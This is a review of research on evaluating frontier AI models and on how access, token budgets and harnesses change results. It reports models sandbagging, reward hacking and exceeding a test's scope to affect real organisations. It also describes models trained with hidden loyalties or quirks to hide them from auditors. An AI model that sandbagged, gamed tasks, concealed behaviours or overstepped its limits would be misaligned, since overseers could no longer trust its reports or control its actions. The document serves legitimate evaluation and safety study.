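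A model may still be sandbagging even if fine-tuning doesn't change its scores. Training on one kind of task did not always improve performance on another. Cedar's hacking score rose by 17 points after training on a solved science question, but Oak, which sandbagged only on hacking, did not improve at hacking after training on other tasks. Training the models to stop refusing requests also did not raise the sandbaggers' scores, although earlier studies had some success with it. So a helpful-only model, which has been trained not to refuse, could still be sandbagging.

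Taylor and colleagues warn that their sandbaggers may differ from real ones. A model that underperforms because of its own goals might have to reason in writing about underperforming, which would make it easier to catch. It might also resist fine-tuning better than a model that depends on a password.

### Fine-tuning as a test for hidden knowledge

The clearest benefit of deeper access appears in a study of knowledge that researchers had tried to erase. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight "unlearning" methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a small open model, Llama 3 8B. They saved checkpoints along the way and added one published model, which gave them 65 models to test. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five used the prompt, and six tampered with the model's activations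 or weights, in some cases by fine-tuning.

The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice biology test. The most successful unlearning method lowered the score to 26%, about what guessing would achieve. The best prompt attack then raised it only to 28%, so an evaluator with black-box access would have reported that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised the score to 66%.

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. The models are unlikely to have learned that much biology in one step, so most of the knowledge had probably survived unlearning.

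Users of a closed model cannot tamper with its weights, so an evaluator mainly wants to know what a clever prompt might achieve. Fine-tuning helps because it gives a cautious estimate of this. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. UK AISI also supplied a private prompt attack whose details most of the researchers did not know. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

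Tampering was less helpful for predicting exactly how well prompt attacks would work. Che and colleagues fitted statistical models that predicted the success of the worst-case prompt attack from the results of other attacks. Allowing tampering attacks among four predictors raised the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83. Perturbing the activations tended to work on the same models as the prompt attacks, but the correlations between their success rates were weaker for UK AISI's private attack.

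A cautious estimate can greatly overstate what users could get out of a model. The 66% figure is realistic if the company publishes the weights. If it doesn't, users may never get far above 28%, and the higher figure mainly shows that the knowledge is still in the model, where a better prompt could find it. All 65 models also came from the same small original, and larger models may behave differently.

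### Black-box tools have often done as well or better

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that evaluators with white-box access could mount stronger attacks, interpret models more thoroughly and fine-tune them. It also argues that evaluators should get information about how the company built the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope.

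*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model and show how the system behaves. The paper did not settle when an auditor needs more access. Researchers have since compared black-box and white-box access directly, and white-box tools have done less well than many people probably expected in 2024.

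In the broadest comparison, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or inventing citations, and not to confess it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With each of the three best tools, all black-box, it succeeded in between 52% and 58% of runs. One tool forced the model to begin its reply with chosen words, another had it write the user's side of the conversation, and the third had it continue plain text outside the chat format.

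White-box tools helped the agent on some models and hindered it on others. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, the tools raised the agent's success rate from 40% to 47%. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. One tool that altered activations to make the model more honest cut the overall success rate to 22%. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent time on false leads.

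Even good internal evidence did not always lead to the right answer. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed the tests but didn't solve the problem. The sparse autoencoder pointed to features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. The same tool helped more with a model that was hostile to AI regulation. The agent detected the hostility in one of 16 runs without the autoencoder and in eight with it, but two of the black-box tools raised that to 15.

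These results do not show that black-box access is enough, for two reasons. First, the winning tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. Without that help, the agent did no better with the same three techniques than with ordinary chat, so much of the gain came from extra elicitation effort. Second, "black-box" here includes options that most customers do not get. Many commercial APIs do not let users write part of the model's reply or drop the chat format. An outside evaluator would have to ask the company for these options, though they reveal far less than the weights would.

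The value of looking inside a model also depends on whether the model's explanations of its decisions are true. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. They trained some models to state their true rule and others to state a false one, and did not train the rest to explain their decisions. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. In some conditions it also saw the model's explanation or the output of one white-box tool.

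| What the agent saw | Accuracy with no explanation training | Accuracy with true explanations | Accuracy with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Ten decisions and the best gradient-based tool | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Asking for explanations worked better than any white-box tool when the explanations were true. When they were false or missing, the best tool added about four or five points by using gradients to estimate how much each fact influenced the decision. Other white-box tools, including sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable improvement. According to Zhong and colleagues, the output of these tools mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt, whether or not the model used them. The gradient-based tool helped most when the agent had little else to go on, adding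 about ten points when there were three decisions instead of ten and no true explanation.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much white-box evidence can add. Let Y be the model's decision on a new case X, D the decisions that the evaluator has already seen, V the model's explanation and W the output of a white-box tool. Adding W can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

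where I, the conditional mutual information, measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If prompting has already revealed everything relevant that W contains, I is zero and the tool adds nothing. This is a warning about how to design such studies. If researchers compare a white-box tool with half-hearted prompting, they may credit the deeper access with a gain that better prompts would also have produced.

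Sometimes the activations contain no trace of what the evaluator is looking for. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to keep a secret and then tried to extract it. White-box tools did better than ordinary questioning, but when the prompts asked for the secret outright, black-box attacks did better still. The model could refuse such a request without retrieving the secret internally, so in many runs there was nothing for the white-box tools to find.

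These are all artificial cases. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied a real one, Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. They asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. Three methods drew out the truth most reliably. Two of them, dropping the chat format and showing the model examples of truthful answers, needed only control over the prompt. The third was fine-tuning the model on honest answers about unrelated subjects.

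The false answers were surprisingly easy to detect. When the researchers asked a censored model to classify its own answers as true or false, it did almost as well as an uncensored model. Probes achieved similar accuracy with less compute. No method got rid of all the false answers. The test probably favours prompting somewhat, because Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully. Prompting might work less well on a model that never did.

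### Searching the training data

Lamerton and Roger planted a behaviour that black-box methods almost completely missed. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts on behalf of a particular politician, but only when the user seemed to hold certain extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it, and hardly ever in others.

Auditors tried five black-box techniques, with varying amounts of background knowledge about the model. They detected nothing when they knew only that models can have hidden objectives, or that a secret loyalty was possible. They also detected nothing when they knew what kind of user would trigger the behaviour. Once they knew the name of the politician the model was loyal to, the best technique worked up to 17% of the time. Each test used only 30 answers, so a technique with a true success rate of 3%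 would have scored zero in about 40% of tests, but the zeros appeared across all the techniques and model sizes. Knowing the politician's name improved detection more than switching techniques did, and a company could share a fact like that without giving deeper access to the model.

The loyalty was easier to find in the training data. Lamerton and Roger mixed the planted conversations with ordinary ones, drew 100 at random and had an AI model rate how worrying each one was. When one conversation in eight was planted, five of the seven with the highest rating were planted. When one in 32 was planted, one of the three with the highest rating was. These counts are small, and the highest rating probably missed more than half of the planted conversations, since a sample of 100 should contain about 12 at the higher concentration and three at the lower. But an auditor needs only one convincing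 example to know where to look next.

The researchers did not try white-box tools, so the result does not cover them. It also depends on the planted conversations looking suspicious when someone reads them. Lamerton and Roger point to recent work on passing traits to a model through data that seems harmless, and an attacker who used such data might escape a search like this one.

### Planted behaviours may be too easy to find

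Most of these results depend on how researchers planted the behaviour. They usually fine-tune a finished model on a narrow set of examples. This can leave unusually clear marks in the activations, which would make white-box tools look better than they are.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this suspicion. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods, and made sure models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They tried four white-box techniques on the 61 models. Success varied widely with the training method, even between models that behaved alike. The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into the model's original training, often produced models that were harder to interpret. Quirks were generally harder still to find in models that had picked them up by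 training on another model's answers. These models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact results may not carry over to frontier models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also measures how much white-box tools help an investigating agent, says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

Black-box results have a similar weakness. In *AuditBench*, the best tool prompted the model to continue plain text. It found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs when the model had learned it from documents, which are also plain text. It was much less useful when the model had learned from example conversations. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confessing, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody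 knows which of these training methods best reproduces the difficulty of auditing a future frontier model.

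## How much do time, computing budget and elicitation effort change the result?

Time, computing budget and elicitation effort can change the result several-fold. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) estimated the length of the longest hacking tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. The estimate rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million, on the same tasks and with the same access to the models. On some other tests, a bigger budget makes almost no difference, and extra time to check the results can lower a score.

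### A score is one point on a curve

A test score describes a model working through a particular harness until the testers stop it. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied the stopping point by giving models far more tokens than usual and noting how many each attempt had used when it first succeeded. For pass-or-fail tasks, the score at a budget of t tokens is then

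S(t) = attempts that succeeded within t tokens ÷ all attempts

A team that runs every attempt to 50 million tokens can work out the result it would have reported with a 10 million token limit, provided the model was not adjusting its work to fit a token limit it had been given.

On UK AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of points. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which it wrote with the AI security company Irregular, the institute gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If every doubling adds the same amount, the curve between those two points looks like this:

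| Tokens per attempt | 2 million | 4 million | 10 million | 20 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Success rate** | 5% | 10% | 18% | 23% | 30% |

Suppose a small non-profit stops testing at 2 million tokens to save money, while a government institute continues to 50 million. The non-profit publishes a score of 5% and the institute publishes 30%. If the danger threshold is 20%, they disagree about whether the model has crossed it, although neither has made a mistake. A reader could reconcile the two scores if both teams reported their token budgets, but McFadyen and colleagues found no token limit in 42 of the 61 published sources they checked.

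If the score is still rising when the testers stop, it is a lower bound on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast it is rising by converting the gain over the last doubling of the budget into points per tenfold increase in budget. They call growth weak if it is below one point. In the example above, growth is about 18 points, so the 30% score is a poor guide to where the curve would end.

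A flat curve may mean that the model has reached its limit, or that it has run into a cap on the number of steps, a timeout or poor memory management. Two of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on "The Last Ones", UK AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, levelled off before 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably could not get any further, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

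### Where a bigger budget helps

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites UK AISI's simulated attacks as a case where the token budget mattered a great deal. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at 100 million. OpenAI does not say whether the 59% is relative or in percentage points, but it is almost certainly relative. On a 32-step attack, a gain of 59 points would be about 19 steps, more than the 16 that the best model before Mythos Preview averaged in total. A relative gain of 59% would take a model from about 10 steps to 16.

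The top end of these curves is based on fewer attempts. For some models, UK AISI had 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens and only five that continued to 100 million. But the budget clearly determined whether any model completed the whole attack. No model that UK AISI tested did so with less than 30 million tokens, so a team with a 10-million-token cap would have reported that none of them could.

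A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. For each of 289 software and hacking tasks, UK AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt with the time a skilled person would need. Token use rose almost in proportion to the human time. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week of work would run into billions. A low cap therefore prevents evaluators of dangerous capabilities from seeing the abilities they care about most.

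Outside hacking, the results are more mixed. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks and compared each model's scores at the budget testers typically allow with its scores at a much larger budget.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
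| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems, so 11.7 points represents between one and two problems. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little because their typical budgets are already large. A team that stopped at 1 million tokens would have missed a much larger gain. HealthBench scores, by contrast, levelled off within 16,000 tokens. UK AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit.

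Newer models also make better use of a large budget than older ones. In UK AISI's data, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete grows about 60% faster over time when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Two institutes with different budgets could therefore disagree about how fast AI is improving, as well as about any one model. UK AISI says the longest task in its set in May 2026 would take an expert 12 hours, so longer estimates, such as 14 hours, are rough extrapolations.

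At UK AISI's 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $3,500 per model, which most independent evaluators could afford. The cost will grow as tasks get longer. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens.

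### The same number of tokens under different rules

Two teams can spend the same number of tokens and still get different results if only one lets the model try again. McFadyen and colleagues allowed repeated answers on every benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, later answers added 25 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they didn't.

They also split a fixed budget among ten separate attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. This raised the average from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where they counted above-median answers as successes. On the mathematics and software benchmarks it added only three to six points, and some of the newest models did worse than with one long attempt.

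Such a score is realistic only if the user can recognise a success. An attacker usually finds out quickly whether an exploit works, and can discard nine failures. A patient with ten answers to a medical question can't easily tell which one is good, so the 78% overstates what most patients would get.

### How much the harness matters

A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. In long tasks the window fills up, and the harness has to select what to keep. One method is compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the work with a summary. McFadyen and colleagues triggered it at 130,000 tokens. Without compaction or a similar method, a model may lose track of its work or have to stop with most of its budget unused.

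OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction. It concludes that a harness without compaction understates what some models can do. An outside team that left compaction out might attribute the low score to the model.

More elaborate harnesses don't always help. METR (2026) compared its default harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI built around their models. Neither product gave Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 a longer time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. The two findings are compatible if most of the loss comes from leaving out something essential that a competent simple harness already includes. But testing two models on one set of tasks is not enough to establish that.

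Harnesses affect tests of safeguards too. UK AISI's experts found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a harness that inserted the attack into the conversation and kept it there across turns. A team that typed each attack by hand might have found the same weakness but thought it much less serious.

### More time for review can lower a score

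METR's initial results for GPT-5.4 implied a time horizon of about 13 hours, meaning that it would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert that long. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from cheating, also called reward hacking. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. A team with the same model, harness and budget but no time for review would have published a figure about twice as high.

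It doesn't follow that 6 hours is the true figure. METR normally counts a run with cheating as a failure, although the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. How much this choice matters became clear in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
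| Leave out those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR also thinks that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If so, two teams' scores could differ partly because their instructions encouraged different amounts of cheating.

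A larger budget may produce more false successes, since it gives the model longer to find a shortcut. A score is a lower bound on the model's capability only if someone has checked that the successes are real.

### What a team can do in one week or four

Evaluators can buy more tokens more easily than they can get more time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes what takes time in an evaluation. The team first gets the model working, which for an unreleased model means setting up access controls and debugging an unfamiliar API. It then chooses and adjusts a harness on a small set of practice tasks. Finally, it runs the model six times on each main task, about 1,000 runs in all.

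Those runs should take about a day, but the software breaks or tasks need fixing, and the team has to restart some runs. The team then checks whether the model had enough tokens, and several people review the runs that a search for cheating has flagged. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, and little of that is computing time.

A team with one week would be working at METR's fastest pace, using existing tasks and software. If something broke, the team would probably have to spend less time adjusting the harness or reading the records. Cutting the harness work tends to make the score too low, and cutting the reading can make it too high. In four weeks, roughly the period the EU's Code of Practice treats as adequate, the same team could fix broken tasks, repeat runs that had hit their token limit and review surprising successes properly. It might also have time to write a few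 new tasks, though timing human experts on long ones could easily take longer.

Evaluators have been fairly open about what they leave out. In May 2026 METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon, explaining that it has limited capacity and sometimes skips releases. It also warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks. UK AISI says it has few human timings for its six longest hacking tasks.

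Evaluators leave some things out by choice. METR concentrated on GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities and not its alignment because it considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic risk at the time, so more weeks would not necessarily have changed its focus.

### Measuring and matching elicitation effort

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. But elicitation effort is harder to measure than token use. Two teams might each spend 100 hours on elicitation, one testing a new idea every hour and the other mostly repairing its software.

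Under its protocol, UK AISI's researchers start from a baseline, run a small pilot and fix any glaring failures. They then try the prompting techniques that might help, and report which ones worked and which failed. The gain over the baseline roughly measures what this effort achieved, though a team can inflate it by starting from a poor baseline.

The institute also adjusts its elicitation to the attacker it has in mind, because attackers differ in skill, knowledge and computing power. This helps evaluators decide how much effort is enough. A month of expert work on a harness is reasonable if they are worried about a hostile state, but the results would overstate what an amateur could do with the same model.

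Nine countries, including the UK and the US, and the EU are trying to make such practices common through a network of institutes, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* tells evaluators to record each change to the set-up, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Such records would help a reader compare two teams. If one team's last ten changes made no difference and the other was still improving its score every day when it stopped, the second team's score is more likely to be too low. However, the guidance does not fully cover agentic tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps and where budget and harness seem to matter most.

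Teams also need a rule for when to stop adding tokens. UK AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a larger budget still lets the model solve harder tasks. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. For example, if five of a hundred $10 attempts succeed, the cost per success is $200. This cost falls at first as the token budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. UK AISI and Irregular suggest looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success.

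These two rules can give different answers. Cost per success is lowest when the next success would cost as much as the average so far, but the model may well keep succeeding after that. So Irregular's measure is a good guide to what an attacker could do cheaply, but an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should keep testing until the curve flattens.

A common minimum harness guards against low scores caused by an evaluator's poor set-up. OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex. It also advises them on getting the best performance from its models, and it gave METR a guide to setting up Codex before METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an easy way to share some of what a company's own testers know. An evaluator who only followed the company's advice would probably miss the same things the company misses, so the minimum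 works best as a check on the evaluator's own harness.

OpenAI also suggests using Codex as a shared harness to compare models from different companies. This keeps the conditions equal, but a harness that one company developed around its own models may not suit a competitor's. OpenAI also proposes running every model through several harnesses chosen in advance, which would reduce that risk.

### Tuning to the test

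The more set-ups a team tries, the more its best score will tend to overstate the model's ability, because one of them is more likely to score well by luck. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on 50 tasks, and the true success rate with every prompt is 50%. If the results were independent, the best prompt would score about 63% on average. The real inflation would usually be smaller, since different prompts tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but there would still be some.

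The usual remedy, which UK AISI uses and METR (2024) recommended in an early protocol, is to practice and test on separate tasks. The international network suggests three sets: two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the rest for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. It calls failing to separate them one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

This split leaves small benchmarks with few tasks for the final score, only 20 to 30 out of 100. With 25 tasks, the measured success rate of a model whose true rate is 50% would have a standard error of ten percentage points, which could hide most of the gain from tuning. The network acknowledges that its percentages are only a starting point and that the number of tasks in each set matters more.

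### How far academic tests lag behind the best set-up

Academic researchers often test weaker models than the best available at the time, and they rarely describe the set-up in full. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models. It compared the tested models with the best public model at the time of testing, using Epoch AI's index of general ability, on which GPT-5 scores 150.

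Across the 12,668 papers that could be placed on the index, the median gap was 10.45 points, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released in February and November 2025, are 7.9 points apart.

The size of this gap depends partly on dates the researchers had to estimate, because most papers don't say when they ran their tests. Among the 746 papers that did give a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Perhaps researchers who report dates also choose better models, or perhaps the estimated dates are too late, which would make the models look more outdated than they were. The lag is real in both groups, but the larger figure is not very reliable.

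Papers also often omit details of the set-up. Many recent models have a setting that lets them reason at length before they answer, and only 21% of the full papers on such models specified whether it was on. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. They give a hypothetical example of how small losses could compound, in which nine features of a set-up each preserve 90% of a model's performance and only 39% is left. In practice, a strength in one feature can make up for a weakness in another.

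Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, so nobody knows how many of the papers' conclusions would change with a better model and setup. They also don't know why researchers chose the models they did. Slow publication and lack of access are possible reasons, and they propose, among other things, that research funders pay for access to newer models.

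## What follows when one group finds a danger and another does not?

A finding that survives checking usually outweighs another group's failure to find anything, whatever access each group had. A null result is strong evidence only if the evaluators were likely to detect the danger had it been present, and evaluators have rarely measured how likely that was. But the two results may not conflict, because the groups may have tested different claims.

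### Did both groups test the same claim?

In its May 2026 guidance for outside evaluators, OpenAI sorts claims into three types. A capability claim is about what a model can do when testers draw out its strongest credible performance. A safeguard claim is about how well a model's protections hold up against a particular attack. A comparison claim is about how different models perform under equivalent conditions.

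Suppose one group reports that a model can break into a company's network, and another reports that it refuses to help with hacking. Both may be right if the first group switched the safeguards off and the second tested the public product. Testers often remove safeguards. OpenAI reports that when it and Anthropic tested each other's models, both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. We can learn little from a high score in such a test about how well the safeguards work.

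Claims that compare models cause a similar confusion. A team that gives every model the same small token budget may correctly report that a new model is no better at hacking than its predecessor, while a team with a much larger budget finds the new model dangerous.

Two capability claims can also differ more than they appear to. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives an example from biology. A model that can spot errors added to published laboratory protocols may still be unable to help a user work out why a real experiment failed. A group that tested the first skill and a group that tested the second might both say they tested "troubleshooting".

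OpenAI's three types leave out misalignment, which concerns what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the hacking safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. A team that ran the same challenge offline would have reported no harm to outsiders, because the model could not have reached them.

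Disagreements about misalignment are harder to settle. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or refute.

### Which access fits which threat?

Even when two groups test the same type of claim, one of them may have had the wrong access for the threat in question.

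| Threat | What evaluators need to test |
|---|---|
| Ordinary customers misuse the product | The deployed system, with its filters and system prompt |
| Skilled attackers misuse the product | The deployed system, with time and tools to build a serious attack |
| Someone steals the weights, or the company publishes them | The weights, including what fine-tuning brings out |
| The model acts against its developer during internal use | Internal versions, their permissions and the company's monitoring |

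Someone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals and retrain it, and no filter on the company's servers will stop them. A black-box test that finds no danger therefore offers little reassurance about a model that may be stolen or released openly. In the unlearning study by Che and colleagues, for example, prompting recovered almost none of the erased biology knowledge, while tampering with the model's internals recovered most of it.

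More powerful testing is not always more realistic. OpenAI says a safeguard test should match the adversary, and warns that a test with too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is.

There is still a good reason to give evaluators more access than attackers will have. The 2024 post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* recommends giving evaluators somewhat deeper access than users get, because if they find no dangerous abilities, that is stronger evidence that users won't find any either.

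### Weighing a finding against a null result

As an example with invented numbers, suppose both groups test the same claim, that the model has a dangerous property. Before any testing, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the claim is true. If it is, a black-box team has a 30% chance of finding the property and a white-box team has a 90% chance. Each team also raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless models.

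Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have the property and 800 don't. The black-box team misses 140 of the 200 and correctly clears 784 of the 800, so 140 of the 924 models it clears are dangerous. Its null result therefore lowers the reader's estimate of the danger only slightly, from 20% to about 15%. The white-box team clears the same number of safe models but misses only 20 dangerous ones, so 20 of the 804 models it clears are dangerous. Its null result lowers the estimate from 20% to about 2.5%.

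This is an application of Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if dangerous) ÷ P(result if harmless)

If d is the detection power and f the false-alarm rate, a finding multiplies the odds that the danger is present by d/f, and a null result multiplies them by (1−d)/(1−f). A black-box finding multiplies the odds by 15 and a white-box finding by 45. When both teams report and their errors are independent, the reader multiplies the odds by each team's factor.

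| Black-box team | White-box team | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Finds nothing | Did not test | 15% |
| Did not test | Finds nothing | 2.5% |
| Finds nothing | Finds nothing | 1.8% |
| Finds nothing | Finds it | 89% |
| Finds it | Finds nothing | 28% |
| Finds it | Finds it | 99% |

When only the white-box team finds the dangerous property, the black-box team's failure to find it hardly matters, because that team usually misses the property even when it is there. When only the black-box team finds it, the model is much less likely to have the property, since the white-box team would probably have found it too. But the chance is still 28%, higher than the starting estimate of 20%, so the finding is worth checking.

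If other people rerun the black-box team's prompts and read the transcripts, and this reduces the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% without rejecting any real findings, the 28% probability rises to 88%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the general rule that the weight of a reproduced finding is one divided by the false-positive rate of the procedure that produced it. Once several people have watched a model write a working exploit, the white-box team's null result is mainly evidence that the team missed something.

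Outsiders cannot always do this checking. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had compromised other organisations' systems during testing. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting this but notes that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified the incidents. If a finding depends on private access, at least one other team with the same access has to confirm it before outsiders can treat it as reproduced.

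Null results are more informative about how often a model does something harmful than about whether it can. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts to distinguish a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time from one that does so 0.5% of the time. If no answer is harmful, the odds that the model is the safer one rise by a factor of about 14. A single harmful answer still raises them by a factor of about seven, since the worse model would be expected to give about five. A null result is nearly useless for much rarer harms, because zero harmful answers in 520 attempts only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one in 174.

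The 20% prior is a guess, and readers will disagree about it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) suggests asking which plausible prior gives the worst answer. With priors from 5% to 50%, the probability of the danger after a white-box null result is between 0.5% and 9%, so a cautious reader would use 9%. After a finding by the black-box team alone, the probability is between 7% and 60%, and rerunning the test is then more useful than arguing about the prior.

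Even when the probability of danger is low, the decision to release the model depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator should approve release only if the odds of danger are 1 to 100 or lower. In the example, the odds are about 1 to 39 if the white-box team finds nothing and about 1 to 55 if both teams find nothing, so the regulator should not approve release in either case.

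### When the teams miss the same things

The table assumes that the teams' errors are independent, meaning that once we know whether the model is dangerous, one team's result doesn't help us predict the other's. Their errors are unlikely to be independent if both teams use the same prompts, tools or advice from the company.

The overlap between the two teams' misses matters most when only the black-box team finds a danger. If the white-box team also runs all the black-box team's tests and would catch everything the black-box team can catch, a finding by the black-box team alone must be a false alarm, and the chance that the danger is real falls from 28% to zero. If the black-box team is instead good at finding exactly the dangers that the white-box team misses, that chance could rise to 56%. When only the white-box team finds a danger, the chance that it is real stays between 88% and 90%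 however much the misses overlap.

Real evaluators do seem to miss the same things. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, had a researcher carry out ten AI safety projects honestly and then sabotage them in 12 further runs, planting 33 flaws. Twenty-five human auditors, who could use AI tools and rerun experiments, examined the records. They missed a planted flaw 74% of the time. On average, nearly five auditors examined the record containing each flaw. If their misses had been independent, about eight of the 33 flaws would have been missed by every auditor who examined them. The actual number was 16. Some flaws were probably harder to find, and every auditor started from the same two AI-written audits, which may have steered them in the same direction. Extra auditors still helped. The average audit fully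 identified 17% of the flaws, while 42% were fully identified by at least one auditor.

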